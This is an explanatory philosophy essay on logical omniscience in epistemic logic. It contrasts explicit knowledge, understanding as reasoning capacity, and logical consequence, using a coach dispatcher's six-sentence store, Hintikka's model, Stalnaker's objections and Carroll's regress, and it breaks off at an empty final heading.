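# Knowledge, understanding and knowability: does full logical consequence describe what an agent knows or what it could know?

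## What is the difference between knowing, understanding and being able to know?

Epistemic logic studies reasoning about knowledge and belief. Philosophers gave it its modern form in the 1950s and 1960s, and economists and computer scientists later used it to describe what the players in a game or the machines in a network know. In its standard systems, an agent (a person, a program or anything else that can know something) who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them, as well as every truth of logic. Logicians call this property logical omniscience, and no human has it. A person can know the rules of chess and have no idea whether White can force a win, even though the rules determine the answer.

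One response separates three things that the word "knowledge" tends to conflate: the facts an agent holds, the agent's capacities for reasoning from those facts, and everything that follows from them. On this view, the standard systems correctly describe what the agent could know, and the mistake is to read them as describing what it does know. To judge this response, we need to define "follows from" exactly and then examine the model that produces the problem.

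### What follows from what

A sentence is a logical consequence of some others if it is true in every case in which they are all true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives this example: if a university charges high fees, only the rich will enrol; it does charge high fees; therefore only the rich will enrol. The premises may be false, but there is no case in which they are both true and the conclusion is false. In another example, the premises are that all swans observed so far have been white and that Smoothy is a swan. These are decent evidence that Smoothy is white, but this is not a logical consequence of them, because Smoothy could be black even if both are true.

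Logicians usually also require that the step hold because of the form of the sentences, not their subject matter. "This is water, therefore this is H₂O" never leads from a truth to a falsehood, but chemists had to discover the connection by experiment. The requirement matters for any claim about what an agent could work out, because an agent could not reach "this is H₂O" by reasoning from "this is water" alone.

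For the set of all consequences of a set of sentences S, logicians write Cn(S). The notation comes from a 1930 paper by the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who, as David Makinson recounts in the foreword to Citkin and Muravitsky's *Consequence Relations* (2021), borrowed the underlying idea from topology. Three properties of Cn will be useful:

- S is part of Cn(S), since every sentence follows from itself.
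- Adding sentences to S never removes anything from Cn(S).
- Cn(Cn(S)) = Cn(S). The consequences of the consequences are already there.

The last property makes Cn(S) a closed set. Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure* defines a set as closed under a relation when its members stand in that relation only to other members. The even numbers, for instance, are closed under adding two, because the result is always another even number. If an agent's knowledge is closed under logical consequence, the agent already knows whatever follows from what it knows.

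Philosophers who argue about "epistemic closure" mostly mean a weaker principle than logical omniscience. In Alspector-Kelly's version, if you know P, and believe Q because P deductively implies it, then you know Q. This principle applies only to people who have already drawn the inference, so someone who knows P but has never thought about Q is a counterexample to logical omniscience but not to closure.

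### A small store of facts

A toy case helps to keep these notions apart. Call the set of sentences in which an agent holds its information its store, and let a coach company's dispatcher have this one, where the arrow means "if … then":

- A
- A → B
- B → C
- C → (D or E)
- D → F
- E → F

A stands for "the river is in flood", B for "the bridge is shut" and C for "the coach has to make a detour". D stands for "the coach takes the north road", E for "the coach takes the south road" and F for "the coach arrives late".

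The simplest way to get something new out of the store is modus ponens, the rule that leads from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" to *q*. It works three times:

1. A and A → B give B.
2. B and B → C give C.
3. C and C → (D or E) give "D or E".

At this point the dispatcher can get no further by modus ponens. The two remaining conditionals lead to F, but one needs D and the other needs E, and the dispatcher has only "D or E". Getting to F takes reasoning by cases. If the coach takes the north road, it is late, and if it takes the south road, it is also late. It takes one or the other, so the dispatcher can tell the passengers it will be late without knowing which road the driver will choose.

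Cn of the store contains the six original sentences, B, C, "D or E", and F. It also contains infinitely many sentences of no interest to a coach company, such as "F or the moon is made of cheese" and "if it is snowing, it is snowing".

Anyone can confirm that F follows from the store without working through the reasoning, by checking all 64 ways of making the six letters true or false. Only three of these make every sentence in the store true. A, B, C and F are true in all three. Of D and E, only D is true in one, only E in another, and both in the third. F therefore follows from the store, and neither D nor E does.

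### Hintikka's model of knowledge

That method of listing the combinations and striking out the ones the information excludes is close to how the standard model of knowledge works. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka introduced the model in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). It starts from a range of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. The agent's information rules some of them out. The agent then counts as knowing a sentence if the sentence is true in every world that remains:

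"Agent *a* knows that *p*" is true at a world *w* if and only if *p* is true at every world compatible with the information *a* has at *w*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates the rule with Zoe, who can hear her yard but cannot see it. The yard may contain a hen, a dog, both or neither, which makes four possible worlds. The hen clucks all the time and the dog never barks. Zoe learns by ruling out worlds, and when she hears clucking, she can rule out the two without a hen. There is a hen in both remaining worlds, so she knows there is a hen. She does not know whether there is a dog, because only one of those worlds has one.

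Hintikka did not take the worlds very seriously as metaphysics. He preferred to speak of scenarios, and Hendricks and Symons (2006), in *Where's the Bridge?*, quote his remark that the philosophers' term is "a symptom of intellectual megalomania". They also point out that the rule does not settle which scenarios are compatible with what the agent knows and which the agent may legitimately ignore (that a demon is faking the clucking, say). They regard settling this as equivalent to defining knowledge. The model takes the division as given and supplies the structure that knowledge then has. Logical omniscience is a feature of that structure.

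### Why the agent in the model knows every consequence

To prove this, suppose the agent knows some sentences, and *q* follows from them. The known sentences are all true in every world compatible with the agent's information, because that is what knowing them means in the model. Since *q* is true in every case in which they are all true, *q* is also true in every compatible world. The agent therefore knows *q* by Hintikka's rule.

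If an agent knows whatever is true in every world compatible with its information, then every agent knows every logical truth, because logical truths are true in all worlds.

The proof does not refer to any inference by the agent, or to the agent's cleverness, memory or patience. If the worlds left open to the dispatcher are exactly the three combinations that fit the store, then the dispatcher knows F in the same sense and to the same degree as A. The model cannot represent the difference between A, which is written in the store, and F, which is four inferences away.

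The same result appears when one writes the logic down as a list of principles. Let K*p* stand for "the agent knows that *p*". A normal modal logic is a set of formulas that contains all the truths of ordinary propositional logic, allows modus ponens, and has two further features:

- **Axiom K:** K(*p* → *q*) → (K*p* → K*q*). An agent who knows a conditional, and knows its first half, knows its second half.
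- **Necessitation:** if *p* is a theorem of the logic, so is K*p*. The agent knows every theorem.

Now suppose *q* follows from *p*, so that *p* → *q* is a theorem. Necessitation gives K(*p* → *q*), and axiom K turns that into K*p* → K*q*. If *q* follows from two premises *p* and *r* together, then *p* → (*r* → *q*) is a theorem, and applying axiom K twice does the job. Longer lists of premises work the same way. (Necessitation does not make every truth known. That the coach is late may be true, but it is no theorem of logic.)

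One principle that epistemic logicians debate is that agents who know something also know that they know it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry explains, this principle holds or fails depending on how one sets up the relation between a world and the worlds the agent cannot rule out there. Axiom K holds however one sets up the relation, so a logician who dislikes omniscience cannot get rid of it by changing which worlds are linked. The logician has to admit worlds that break the laws of logic, change the rule for the operator K, or keep the formalism and read K as something other than "knows".

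The model overstates what agents know, sometimes absurdly. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, sets out a family of closure conditions that follow from it. An agent who knows *p* also knows "*p* or *q*" for any *q*, including sentences about things the agent has never heard of. Every agent also knows every tautology, however long, though Jago notes that some sentences are too long for any physical agent to parse, let alone accept.

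Idealizing agents as logically omniscient is seriously misleading in some applications. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, mention computer security, where one wants to reason about an adversary who cannot factor a very large number. The factors follow from elementary arithmetic, so a logically omniscient adversary who knew the arithmetic would know them at once. An analysis that assumed such an adversary would not describe the real ones that security engineers have to worry about.

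Hintikka already acknowledged in *Knowledge and Belief* that someone who knows *p* "may fail to see that p entails q", so one cannot infer "he knows that *q*" from "he knows that *p*". He kept his rules but reinterpreted them. Work on the problem continues, and *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes the task as finding the right balance between idealization and the logical abilities of the agents in the model.

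### Three notions in place of one

The proposal to separate knowing, understanding and being able to know reinterprets K and adds two notions to describe what K does not.

Explicit knowledge is what an agent holds in a form it can use without further inference. *Logic of Awareness for Nested Knowledge* (2024) defines it similarly, as what an agent with limited reasoning ability actually knows at a given moment. The dispatcher's explicit knowledge is at first the six sentences in the store. Once the dispatcher has worked out that the bridge is shut, B is explicit knowledge too. According to *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, explicit knowledge has no standard model, whereas possible worlds are the standard model for "implicit" knowledge, in the broad sense that includes everything that follows from what the agent knows.

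Understanding, on the view at issue here, is a set of reasoning capacities for a subject, which determines what the agent can do with the facts it has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes a student who memorizes many facts from a textbook but seems to understand very little. Three dispatchers could likewise have the same store of six sentences. The first can only recite them. The second can also use modus ponens, and gets as far as "D or E". The third can use modus ponens and reason by cases, and gets to F. Since all three start with the same facts, those facts cannot explain why only the third warns the passengers.

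The third notion, Cn of the store, is the set of everything that follows from the stored facts, no matter who holds them or how badly they reason. The proposal is to read this set as what the agent could know. Here, an agent "could know" a sentence if some correct chain of reasoning leads to it from the store without new observations. The chain can be any length, take any amount of time and use any rules. In this sense, all three dispatchers could know that the coach will be late, including the one who can only recite.

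*When logic lays down the law* (2018), a paper about agents who draw conclusions from a body of law, makes a very similar division. It gives each agent a stock of explicit knowledge and a "logical intelligence", which is a set of valid inference rules. What the agent can infer always includes the stock and never goes beyond what the stock entails. The paper's inference function works one step at a time. If the only rule is modus ponens, applying the function to the dispatcher's store adds B, and applying it again adds C. Cn has no such stages, so it doesn't help determine how far a real reasoner has got.

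In the seventeenth century Pierre de Fermat asserted that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994, but the theorem followed from axioms that mathematicians had accepted long before. If Hintikka's model describes what people actually know, then every number theorist who knew those axioms in 1950 also knew Fermat's Last Theorem. Jago cites the theorem against the idea that deduction never yields new information, because it is hard to claim that mathematicians learned nothing when they got the proof.

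Separating the three notions makes the description less strange. The theorem was always in Cn of the axioms, and it was knowable in the sense just given, but it became explicit knowledge only in the 1990s. It is harder to say where understanding comes in. Wiles relied on theories that nobody had in Fermat's day. A mathematical theory is partly a stock of results and partly a way of reasoning, so mathematicians probably gained both in between.

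## Is what an agent knows a stored list of facts?

The dispatcher's explicit knowledge was easy to describe because it was a list of six sentences. Many philosophers and computer scientists take this kind of description literally. On the sentence-storage view, to know or believe something is to have a sentence to that effect stored, whether in a database or in a person's memory. Philosophers who think that people reason in an inner language sometimes call this store the "belief box". Anna believes that the river is in flood if her box contains an inner sentence with that meaning. Knowledge takes more than storage, since the sentence must at least be true. But the question of what else an agent must hold is much the same for knowledge and belief, and most writers discussed below move freely between the two.

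### Lists, and what follows from them

Halpern and Pucella give the formal version. They attach a set of sentences C(*w*) to each world *w* and adopt this rule:

K*p* is true at *w* if and only if *p* is a member of C(*w*).

Hintikka's rule refers to every world compatible with the agent's information, whereas this rule refers only to the list. If the list contains the dispatcher's six sentences, K(A) is true and K(B) is false until the dispatcher adds B. This removes logical omniscience, but it also removes any connection between the items on the list and what follows from them, which people who build knowledge bases want to describe as well.

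Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, therefore used one operator for explicit belief and another for implicit belief. An agent explicitly believes what it actively holds to be true, and implicitly believes whatever follows from that. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, trace implicit belief to a reading of K that Hintikka discussed but did not favour.

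Lorini's *In Praise of Belief Bases* (2018) combines this split with the storage view. Each agent explicitly believes the sentences in its belief base, and implicitly believes whatever follows from them together with the common ground, which is what all the agents commonly take for granted. In a version of Lorini's example that uses the dispatcher's sentences, the driver's base contains only "the river is in flood". The dispatcher's base contains that sentence and "the driver explicitly believes that the river is in flood". It is common ground that a flood shuts the bridge. Both therefore implicitly believe that the bridge is shut, and the dispatcher implicitly believes that the driver implicitly believes it. Neither explicitly believes that the bridge is shut. Lorini still uses possible worlds but constructs them from the belief bases, arguing that the usual models don't explain where an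 agent's alternatives come from.

Levesque defines explicit belief using "situations" rather than a stored list. Situations replace possible worlds, and they can leave a sentence neither true nor false, or make it both. An agent explicitly believes whatever is true in every situation it allows. Suppose the dispatcher allows every situation in which the six stored sentences are true. The dispatcher then explicitly believes "A or the moon is made of cheese", because this is true wherever A is true. But the dispatcher does not explicitly believe B. In some of these situations A is both true and false, so the conditional A → B, read as "not-A or B", is true because not-A is true, even if B is not. Levesque's believer therefore draws some inferences without limit but cannot rely on modus ponens. Ho, in *On the Epistemic Foundations of Agent Theories*, objects that this is strictly a kind of implicit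 belief, because the agent still has to infer much of what it "explicitly" believes.

### Awareness as a filter

Awareness logic starts from implicit knowledge and removes some of it. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced it in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985), on the principle that one must be aware of a concept before one can have beliefs about it. The model gives the agent a set of sentences, its awareness set, in addition to the usual worlds. The agent explicitly knows *p* if and only if two conditions hold:

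- *p* is true in every world the agent considers possible.
- *p* is in the agent's awareness set.

In *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, Giordani describes this combination of implicit belief and awareness as the standard framework and proposes to replace it.

The dispatcher example shows why one might want to. F ("the coach arrives late") follows from the store, so it meets the first condition from the start. Whether the dispatcher knows F therefore depends only on whether F is in the awareness set. Dispatchers are aware, in the ordinary sense, that coaches can arrive late, and this one may be wondering whether F is true. If the set represents ordinary awareness, the dispatcher counts as knowing F before doing any reasoning. To avoid this, one can restrict the set to sentences the dispatcher has already recognized as true, but then it is no different from the stored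 list.

The logic permits either reading because it puts no constraints on the set. In *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, Rohit Parikh complains more generally that people start with a logic that yields omniscience and adjust it without settling what they are trying to model. Parikh asks for a criterion for measuring what someone knows. The storage view at least offers one: whether the sentence is in the store.

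### Stalnaker's case against the list

Robert Stalnaker argued against that criterion in *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I* (1991). He also objected to omniscience as an idealization, since an agent who already has every consequence of its information has no need to compute anything. But he did not think that treating knowledge as stored sentences solved the problem.

One objection to treating knowledge as a stored list is that it leaves almost no laws about what an agent knows. Halpern and Pucella set out a theorem that, for any finite list of sentences, there is a model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences. A list containing only *p* refutes every law of the form "whoever knows *p* also knows *q*", where *q* is any sentence other than *p*. The empty list refutes every law of the form "everyone knows *q*". Only ordinary propositional logic remains, with "the agent knows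 that *p*" as an unanalysed unit. Awareness logic adds no laws to this if an agent may consider no world possible. If the agent must consider at least one world possible, the only added law is that it cannot know a set of sentences that could not all be true together.

One could add rules about which lists are allowed, for example that a list containing a conjunction must contain both halves. But Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019) reply in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* that such rules either look ad hoc or give up the leading idea that the things we know are as finely divided as sentences.

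Stalnaker argues that even a good reasoner, who is neither careless nor forgetful, would not store every consequence of what they know, because they have no reason to store the obvious ones. In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman similarly advises people not to fill their minds with trivialities, a principle he calls "clutter avoidance". A dispatcher who has written down "the river is in flood" gains nothing by adding "the river is in flood or it is snowing". Someone who could deduce anything instantly would never need to write down a consequence and could keep a shorter list than anyone else, so closure under logical consequence is a bad description of the store even as an ideal.

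Stalnaker also objects that most of what we ordinarily believe is not stored. If asked whether a coach is heavier than a bicycle, or whether 4,017 is more than 4,016, the dispatcher would answer at once, and it would be odd to say that the dispatcher had just found out. Yet it is hard to believe that a sentence about coaches and bicycles was already stored in memory, and there cannot be one for every pair of numbers.

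Defenders of storage can reply that the store contains a core of beliefs, and that people also count as believing whatever obviously follows from it. I find this sensible, but they then concede that believing something is not the same as having a sentence in store. Their reply also makes belief depend on what counts as obvious, which varies with how hard the agent is expected to think. For this reason, Klassen and colleagues argue that a single kind of explicit belief is not enough.

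The store need not consist of sentences either. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz warns against assuming that it does, and suggests that people hold information in a variety of formats. Suppose the dispatcher remembers a map with 20 stops. The dispatcher can tell which stop is further north in any of the 190 pairs. A list would need a separate sentence for many of these facts, or a few sentences and some reasoning, whereas the dispatcher can read each fact off the map.

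Stalnaker's last objection is that an agent may be unable to retrieve what it has stored. The dispatcher may have learned the relief driver's name but be unable to recall it while the passengers wait, then remember it that evening without help. The name was stored and no inference was missing, but the dispatcher could not use it. "A coach is heavier than a bicycle" was not stored, yet it was available immediately. If what matters is accessibility, meaning how readily an agent can use information to answer a question, then information doesn't have to be stored to be accessible, and storing it doesn't guarantee that it will be.

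Kaplan and Schubert (2000) model an agent's belief mechanism as well as its contents. Their believer has a "belief machine" with two operations. TELL gives the machine a new sentence, and ASK checks whether the agent believes a given sentence and returns yes or no. The inferences that come easily to a believer depend on how this machine works. Kaplan and Schubert see no reason to expect a simple set of logical constraints to describe those inferences.

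### Beliefs we have and beliefs we are ready to form

Robert Audi's *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994) offers the storage view some help with the coach and the bicycle. A dispositional belief is one that a person holds without currently thinking about it. Even when asleep, the dispatcher still believes that the river is in flood. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief that the person doesn't yet have. Both produce a prompt "yes" when someone asks, but the person retrieves the answer from memory in the first case and forms a belief on the spot in the second.

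On this account, the dispatcher was ready to believe that coaches are heavier than bicycles, but did not believe it until the question came up. Stalnaker's examples of unstored beliefs would therefore not be beliefs. The account also implies that people often speak loosely when they say that someone "already knew" something.

Audi distinguishes retrieving an answer from forming a new one, regardless of how hard either is. Forming an answer may take one trivial step, while retrieving a half-forgotten name may take all day. But the difference between retrieving and forming may not be clear in human memory. Hawke and colleagues mention that people may reconstruct memories from a sparse base of information instead of reading them off a record. To the extent that they do, remembering that the bridge was shut last spring partly involves working it out again. Audi's distinction is clearest for a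 database, where one can check whether an entry was there before the query.

### What comes with a piece of knowledge

These objections leave open whether knowing one thing ever guarantees knowing another before the agent makes an inference. Ho thinks it does not. Actual knowledge does not seem to obey any nontrivial logical law, and we cannot infer what else an agent knows from the fact that it knows certain sentences. Ho does not conclude that actual knowledge is unimportant. A travelling salesman can act on the shortest route only after finding it, even though the map already determines which route that is. But a logic of actual knowledge alone must allow for agents who cannot draw even the most elementary inference, and Ho thinks this makes it useless for describing rational agents.

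Hawke and colleagues disagree about the law. If Smith knows that Jones is horrendously late, Smith knows that Jones is late. If this required an inference, Smith could fail to make it, and so know that Jones is horrendously late without knowing that Jones is late. They think this is impossible, however tired or confused Smith may be, because Jones's being late is part of what Smith knows in knowing that Jones is horrendously late.

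Having a sentence stored in memory is not enough for knowing what it says. Someone who doesn't speak English could memorize "Jones is horrendously late" and be unable to answer whether Jones is late. We would not normally say that this person knows that Jones is horrendously late. A defender of the view that knowledge is a stored list might cite such a case, but it is evidence against that view.

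To say when one content is part of another, Hawke and colleagues give each sentence two components. One is its truth conditions, the set of worlds in which it is true. The other is its topic, what it is about. "2 + 2 = 4" and "equilateral triangles are equiangular" are true in the same worlds, namely all of them, but one is about numbers and the other about triangles. The content of *p* includes the content of *q* if and only if:

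- *q* is true in every world in which *p* is true; and
- the topic of *q* is part of the topic of *p*.

Words like "not", "and" and "or" add nothing to a sentence's topic. "Snow is not white" has the same topic as "snow is white", and "*p* and *q*" has the same topic as "*p* or *q*", which is the topics of *p* and *q* merged. If *a* ⊕ *b* is the merger of topics *a* and *b*, then *a* is part of *b* when *a* ⊕ *b* = *b*, that is, when merging *a* into *b* adds nothing.

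It follows that whoever knows "*p* and *q*" knows *p*. But someone can know *p* without knowing "*p* or *q*", because *q* may bring in a new topic. An example from Stalnaker is William III, who ruled England from 1689 to 1702. William may have known that England could avoid war with France. That entails that England could avoid nuclear war with France, but William did not know this, because he had no concept of nuclear weapons. Reports of speech follow the same pattern. If Mary said that Smith and Jones were both on time, she said, in part, that Smith was on time. If William said that England would go to war, he did not thereby say anything about a nuclear arsenal.

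The theory therefore gives actual knowledge more structure than a list does, and removes the absurd consequences about things the agent has never heard of. It is much less helpful with the dispatcher. Suppose that the dispatcher holds the six sentences together as one body of information. The accounts then differ over what the dispatcher knows before doing any reasoning:

| Sentence | Stored list | Levesque-style situations | Worlds plus topic | Worlds alone |
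| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A or the moon is made of cheese | no | yes | no | yes |
| B | no | no | yes | yes |
| F | no | no | yes | yes |

The topic filter removes anything about the moon, since nothing in the store is about it. But the store is about bridges and late arrivals, so B and F pass both tests. Awareness logic gives the same answers if the agent is aware of every sentence built from A to F and of no others.

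Hawke and colleagues recognize that topics alone cannot explain every failure to draw a consequence, so they add that people can hold information in separate frames of mind and fail to combine it. Someone may know that Mary's home is in New York and Fred's is in Boston, and also know which city is further north, without realizing that a visit to Fred would take Mary north. (They also argue that drawing an inference can destroy knowledge as well as add to it.) Within a single frame of mind, however, their logic still implies that anyone who knows *p* and "if *p* then *q*" knows *q*. To explain the dispatcher's ignorance of F, they would have to say that the six sentences are spread over several frames. That may be true of some dispatchers, but it is hard to accept for one who has all six on a single sheet of paper and is still thinking.

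Mathematics raises a more serious problem. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose it is true, and so true in every possible world. "Goldbach's conjecture is true or it is not" is also true in every world and has the same topic. If content consists only of a topic and the worlds where a sentence is true, the two have the same content. Anyone who knows the trivial one then knows the conjecture, so Goldbach would already have known it in 1742.

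Hawke and colleagues find this implausible and consider admitting mathematically impossible worlds, in which the conjecture is false. But a variant of the problem remains, because if the conjecture follows from the axioms of arithmetic, anyone who knows the conjunction of the axioms and the trivial disjunction also knows the conjecture. Blocking this result in the same way requires worlds that break the laws of logic. With enough of those worlds, any two different sentences have different contents, which the theory was meant to avoid. Hawke and colleagues prefer to change what it takes to know a conjunction, so that a person can know its parts in different frames of mind. This again leaves closure in place within each frame.

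For simpler cases they borrow a defence from Stalnaker. Their logic implies that anyone who knows that roses are red also knows the result of putting a thousand "not"s in front of that sentence. A person may well hesitate over the longer sentence, but on their account the person lacks knowledge of what it means, not knowledge about roses. This defence is fairly convincing for a string of negations. They acknowledge that it is much less convincing for Goldbach's conjecture, because people can fully understand the conjecture and still not know whether it is true.

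Recent work on the approach has the same limit. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* analyses ignorance rather than knowledge. In its main system, an agent is ignorant whether *p* if the agent does not grasp the topic of *p*, or considers both *p* and not-*p* possible. Agents can therefore be ignorant about some logical truths, and about some sentences logically equivalent to what they know. For example, let *p* be "England can avoid war with France" and *q* be "England can avoid nuclear war with France". Then *p* is equivalent to "*p*, and either *q* or not *q*". William III grasps the topic of the first but not of the second, so he is ignorant about the second even if he is not ignorant about the first.

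But under one of the system's rules, an agent who grasps the topic of a theorem is not ignorant of whether it is true. Take a tautology that fills a page but is built entirely from "it is raining" and "it is cold". Anyone who grasps what rain and cold are is not ignorant of whether it is true, even if they haven't read it. The rule fits William, who lacked a concept. It doesn't explain why only one of the three dispatchers can tell the passengers that the coach will be late, since all three have the concepts they need.

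## Is understanding a set of reasoning capacities?

The three dispatchers have the same concepts and the same six sentences, so these don't explain why only the third can warn the passengers. The remaining difference is that the third dispatcher can reason by cases. This ability is not knowledge of one more fact, and telling the other two that F is true if the other sentences are would not give it to them. Lewis Carroll, the logician who wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, showed why in a short dialogue published in 1895.

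### Carroll's regress

In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the two characters discuss a fragment of Euclid. It has two premises and a conclusion (relabelled here to avoid a clash with the dispatcher's letters):

- P: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- Q: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

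The Tortoise accepts P and Q, but does not yet accept that Z must be true if they are, and challenges Achilles to force it to accept Z by logic alone. Achilles asks the Tortoise to grant the missing link:

- H1: If P and Q are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants this, and Achilles writes it in his notebook. He now expects the Tortoise to accept Z, because Z follows from P, Q and H1. But that is another hypothetical, which the Tortoise has not yet granted:

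- H2: If P, Q and H1 are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise also grants H2, and then they need H3. When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

The notebook is a store in the sense used here. Each round adds a sentence to it, but no round gets the Tortoise to Z. Each added sentence is true in every possible case, because Z follows from P and Q. Adding these sentences therefore doesn't enlarge Cn of the notebook, which has contained Z since P and Q went in. Achilles cannot supply the step from the sentences to Z by writing another one.

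The first dispatcher, who can only recite, is in the Tortoise's position. The store contains A and A → B. If someone adds "if A and A → B are both true, then B is true", this dispatcher can recite a seventh sentence but still does not conclude that the bridge is shut.

According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), nobody responded to Carroll's dialogue in his lifetime, but philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic.

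### Ryle's conclusion

Gilbert Ryle used Carroll's puzzle in a general attack on the idea that intelligence consists in knowing truths. *Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1945) describes a pupil who understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but fails to see that the conclusion follows. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil adds this to what he knows and still fails to see that the conclusion follows, so the teacher offers another hypothetical, and so on.

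Ryle argues that the teacher has mistaken an ability for a piece of information. Knowing a rule of inference means being able to move from accepting some facts to accepting others. People show that they know it by drawing valid inferences and catching fallacies, which they may do well without ever having heard the rule stated. As Ryle puts it, "The dull reasoner is not ignorant; he is inefficient." Similarly, he says, a weak chess player could memorize every maxim of good play that a strong player taught him and still play badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position on the board.

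The philosophers Ryle was attacking, whom he called intellectualists, can reply that the regress starts only if using a fact requires a separate act of consulting it. If stored knowledge can guide action without deliberation, as Jason Stanley argues, then no further fact is needed to apply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* answers that the stored facts then explain nothing, because the automatic guidance is explanation enough. Besson is more sympathetic to Ryle, but argues in *Knowing how to reason logically* that Ryle's account does not explain how ordinary reasoners exercise their logical ability when they reason, and does little to avoid the regress either.

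Carroll's regress shows that something other than another stored sentence has to take an agent from old sentences to new ones. That is probably less than Ryle wanted, because it doesn't show that the ability to infer is a kind of knowledge, or even a skill. A pocket calculator also gets from inputs to outputs without consulting a rule.

### Three accounts of understanding as ability

Several philosophers have since explained understanding in terms of abilities. Alison Hills calls the relevant ability "cognitive control". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives her example of someone who believes, on another person's word, that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy. This person may have only a dim sense of how the two claims are related. To understand why it is right to give, the person must also be able to draw a variety of inferences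 from that relationship.

Baumberger (2011), in *Types of understanding*, modifies Hills's list of abilities to make it more exact. Suppose *q* is the reason why *p*. Someone who understands why *p* can, at least to some extent:

1. follow and give an explanation that shows how *p* depends on *q*;
2. conclude that *p*, or that probably *p*, from the information that *q*;
3. do the same in similar cases, by working out what would happen if something like *q* were true, and by using it to explain something like *p*.

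A dispatcher who understands why the coach is late can therefore explain how the flood leads to the delay, predict the delay from the flood, and work out how a landslide at the bridge would affect the coach.

Daniel Wilkenfeld's 2013 account is about representations more generally. On this account, to understand something is to have a mental representation of it that one could modify in small ways to draw useful inferences about it or act on it effectively. The context determines which modifications matter and what counts as useful. The representation need not consist of sentences. For example, a dispatcher who remembers a map of the stops could mentally delete the bridge and trace the way round.

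Rancourt (2016), in *Understanding and Its Role in Inquiry*, treats a subject as a set of questions. To understand the subject is to be able to extract the relevant information from what one has and use it, with the relevant mental operations, to answer those questions. Either step can fail. Most people know the word "dreamt" but cannot produce it when asked for an English word ending in "mt", which is a failure of extraction. Someone who recalls that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, but doesn't infer that Socrates is mortal, has extracted the right information and failed to use it.

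Rancourt argues that storing beliefs about what is relevant to what would make the extraction problem worse. If these beliefs are stored with everything else, the thinker has to find the relevant ones among them. If they are stored separately, the thinker has the same problem there. The argument resembles Carroll's, but it concerns how the thinker chooses what to use rather than how the thinker uses it.

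This adds to the idea of understanding as a set of inference rules, because a dispatcher could spend all morning inferring clutter like "the river is in flood or it is snowing" without breaking any rule of logic or ever getting to the timetable. Rancourt's account also explains why understanding comes in degrees. People understand a subject better if they can answer more of its questions, or more central ones, or answer them more reliably, and someone can do better in one of these ways but worse in another. Someone who has memorized the main facts may answer a few questions very reliably, while someone who works things out makes more mistakes but can deal with questions nobody has asked before.

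### Is understanding just more knowledge?

Other philosophers think that understanding is nothing more than knowledge. *Is understanding reducible?* (Ross 2018) describes how this view developed. In its simplest form, understanding why something happened is the same as knowing why it happened. A case adapted from Duncan Pritchard poses a problem for this simple version. A house burns down because of faulty wiring. One person learns this from a very reliable informant, while an experienced electrician works it out by examining the scene. Both know why the house burned down, but the electrician understands it better.

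Paulina Sliwa and Christoph Kelp therefore reduce understanding to a body of knowledge rather than a single item. The electrician knows more about how wires fail and why houses burn, and the better understanding consists in this additional knowledge. Sliwa compares the view to physicalism about the mind, on which someone is in a mental state in virtue of a complex underlying physical state. Kelp adds that the knowledge must be well connected, because someone can know a lot about a subject without being able to use the pieces together.

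Baumberger, following Hills, replies that abilities are not extra pieces of knowledge. A person could know how global warming depends on greenhouse gases, and what would have happened at other concentrations, and still be unable to apply this to a new case. But as Ross points out, someone who reduces understanding to knowledge can accept that it involves abilities and hold that those abilities depend on what the person knows. Emily Sullivan argues that even ordinary knowledge requires abilities. On her view, a person knows that a traffic light is red only if they would have noticed had it been green.

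Another objection is that people can understand things through false beliefs, which are not knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Catherine Elgin's example of Copernicus, who wrongly believed that the Earth travels round the sun in a circle but seems to have understood the motion of the planets better than Ptolemy did. Pritchard suggests that scientists can use an idealization without believing it. This works well for the ideal gas law, which physicists teach as an idealization, but not for Copernicus, who believed that the orbit was circular. Ross makes the more modest objection that a high level of understanding depends on a large network of commitments, and it is not plausible that all of them amount to knowledge.

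Ross also proposes a test. If understanding consists wholly in knowledge, only gaining knowledge or connecting it better can directly improve it. Suppose the second dispatcher, who so far can only use modus ponens, learns to reason by cases. This dispatcher now understands the timetable better, but it is hard to say what new fact accounts for the improvement. It cannot be F, because a colleague could have told the dispatcher F by telephone without making them any better at handling the next closure. Sliwa and Kelp would presumably say that the old knowledge is now better connected. But if a connection is another known sentence, the Tortoise can accept it and still not draw the conclusion. If it is a readiness to infer some sentences from others, it is a reasoning capacity.

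So the reduction seems to work only if "well connected" includes what the capacity view calls capacities. Its supporters are right, however, that general reasoning ability is not enough for understanding a subject. A dispatcher with perfect logic but no stored knowledge would understand nothing about coaches. Reasoning by cases is as useful in cookery as in transport, but being able to do it does not make anyone a cook. If understanding is a set of capacities *for a subject*, these must include finding and using what one knows about that subject, as they do on Rancourt's account.

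### A store plus a set of rules

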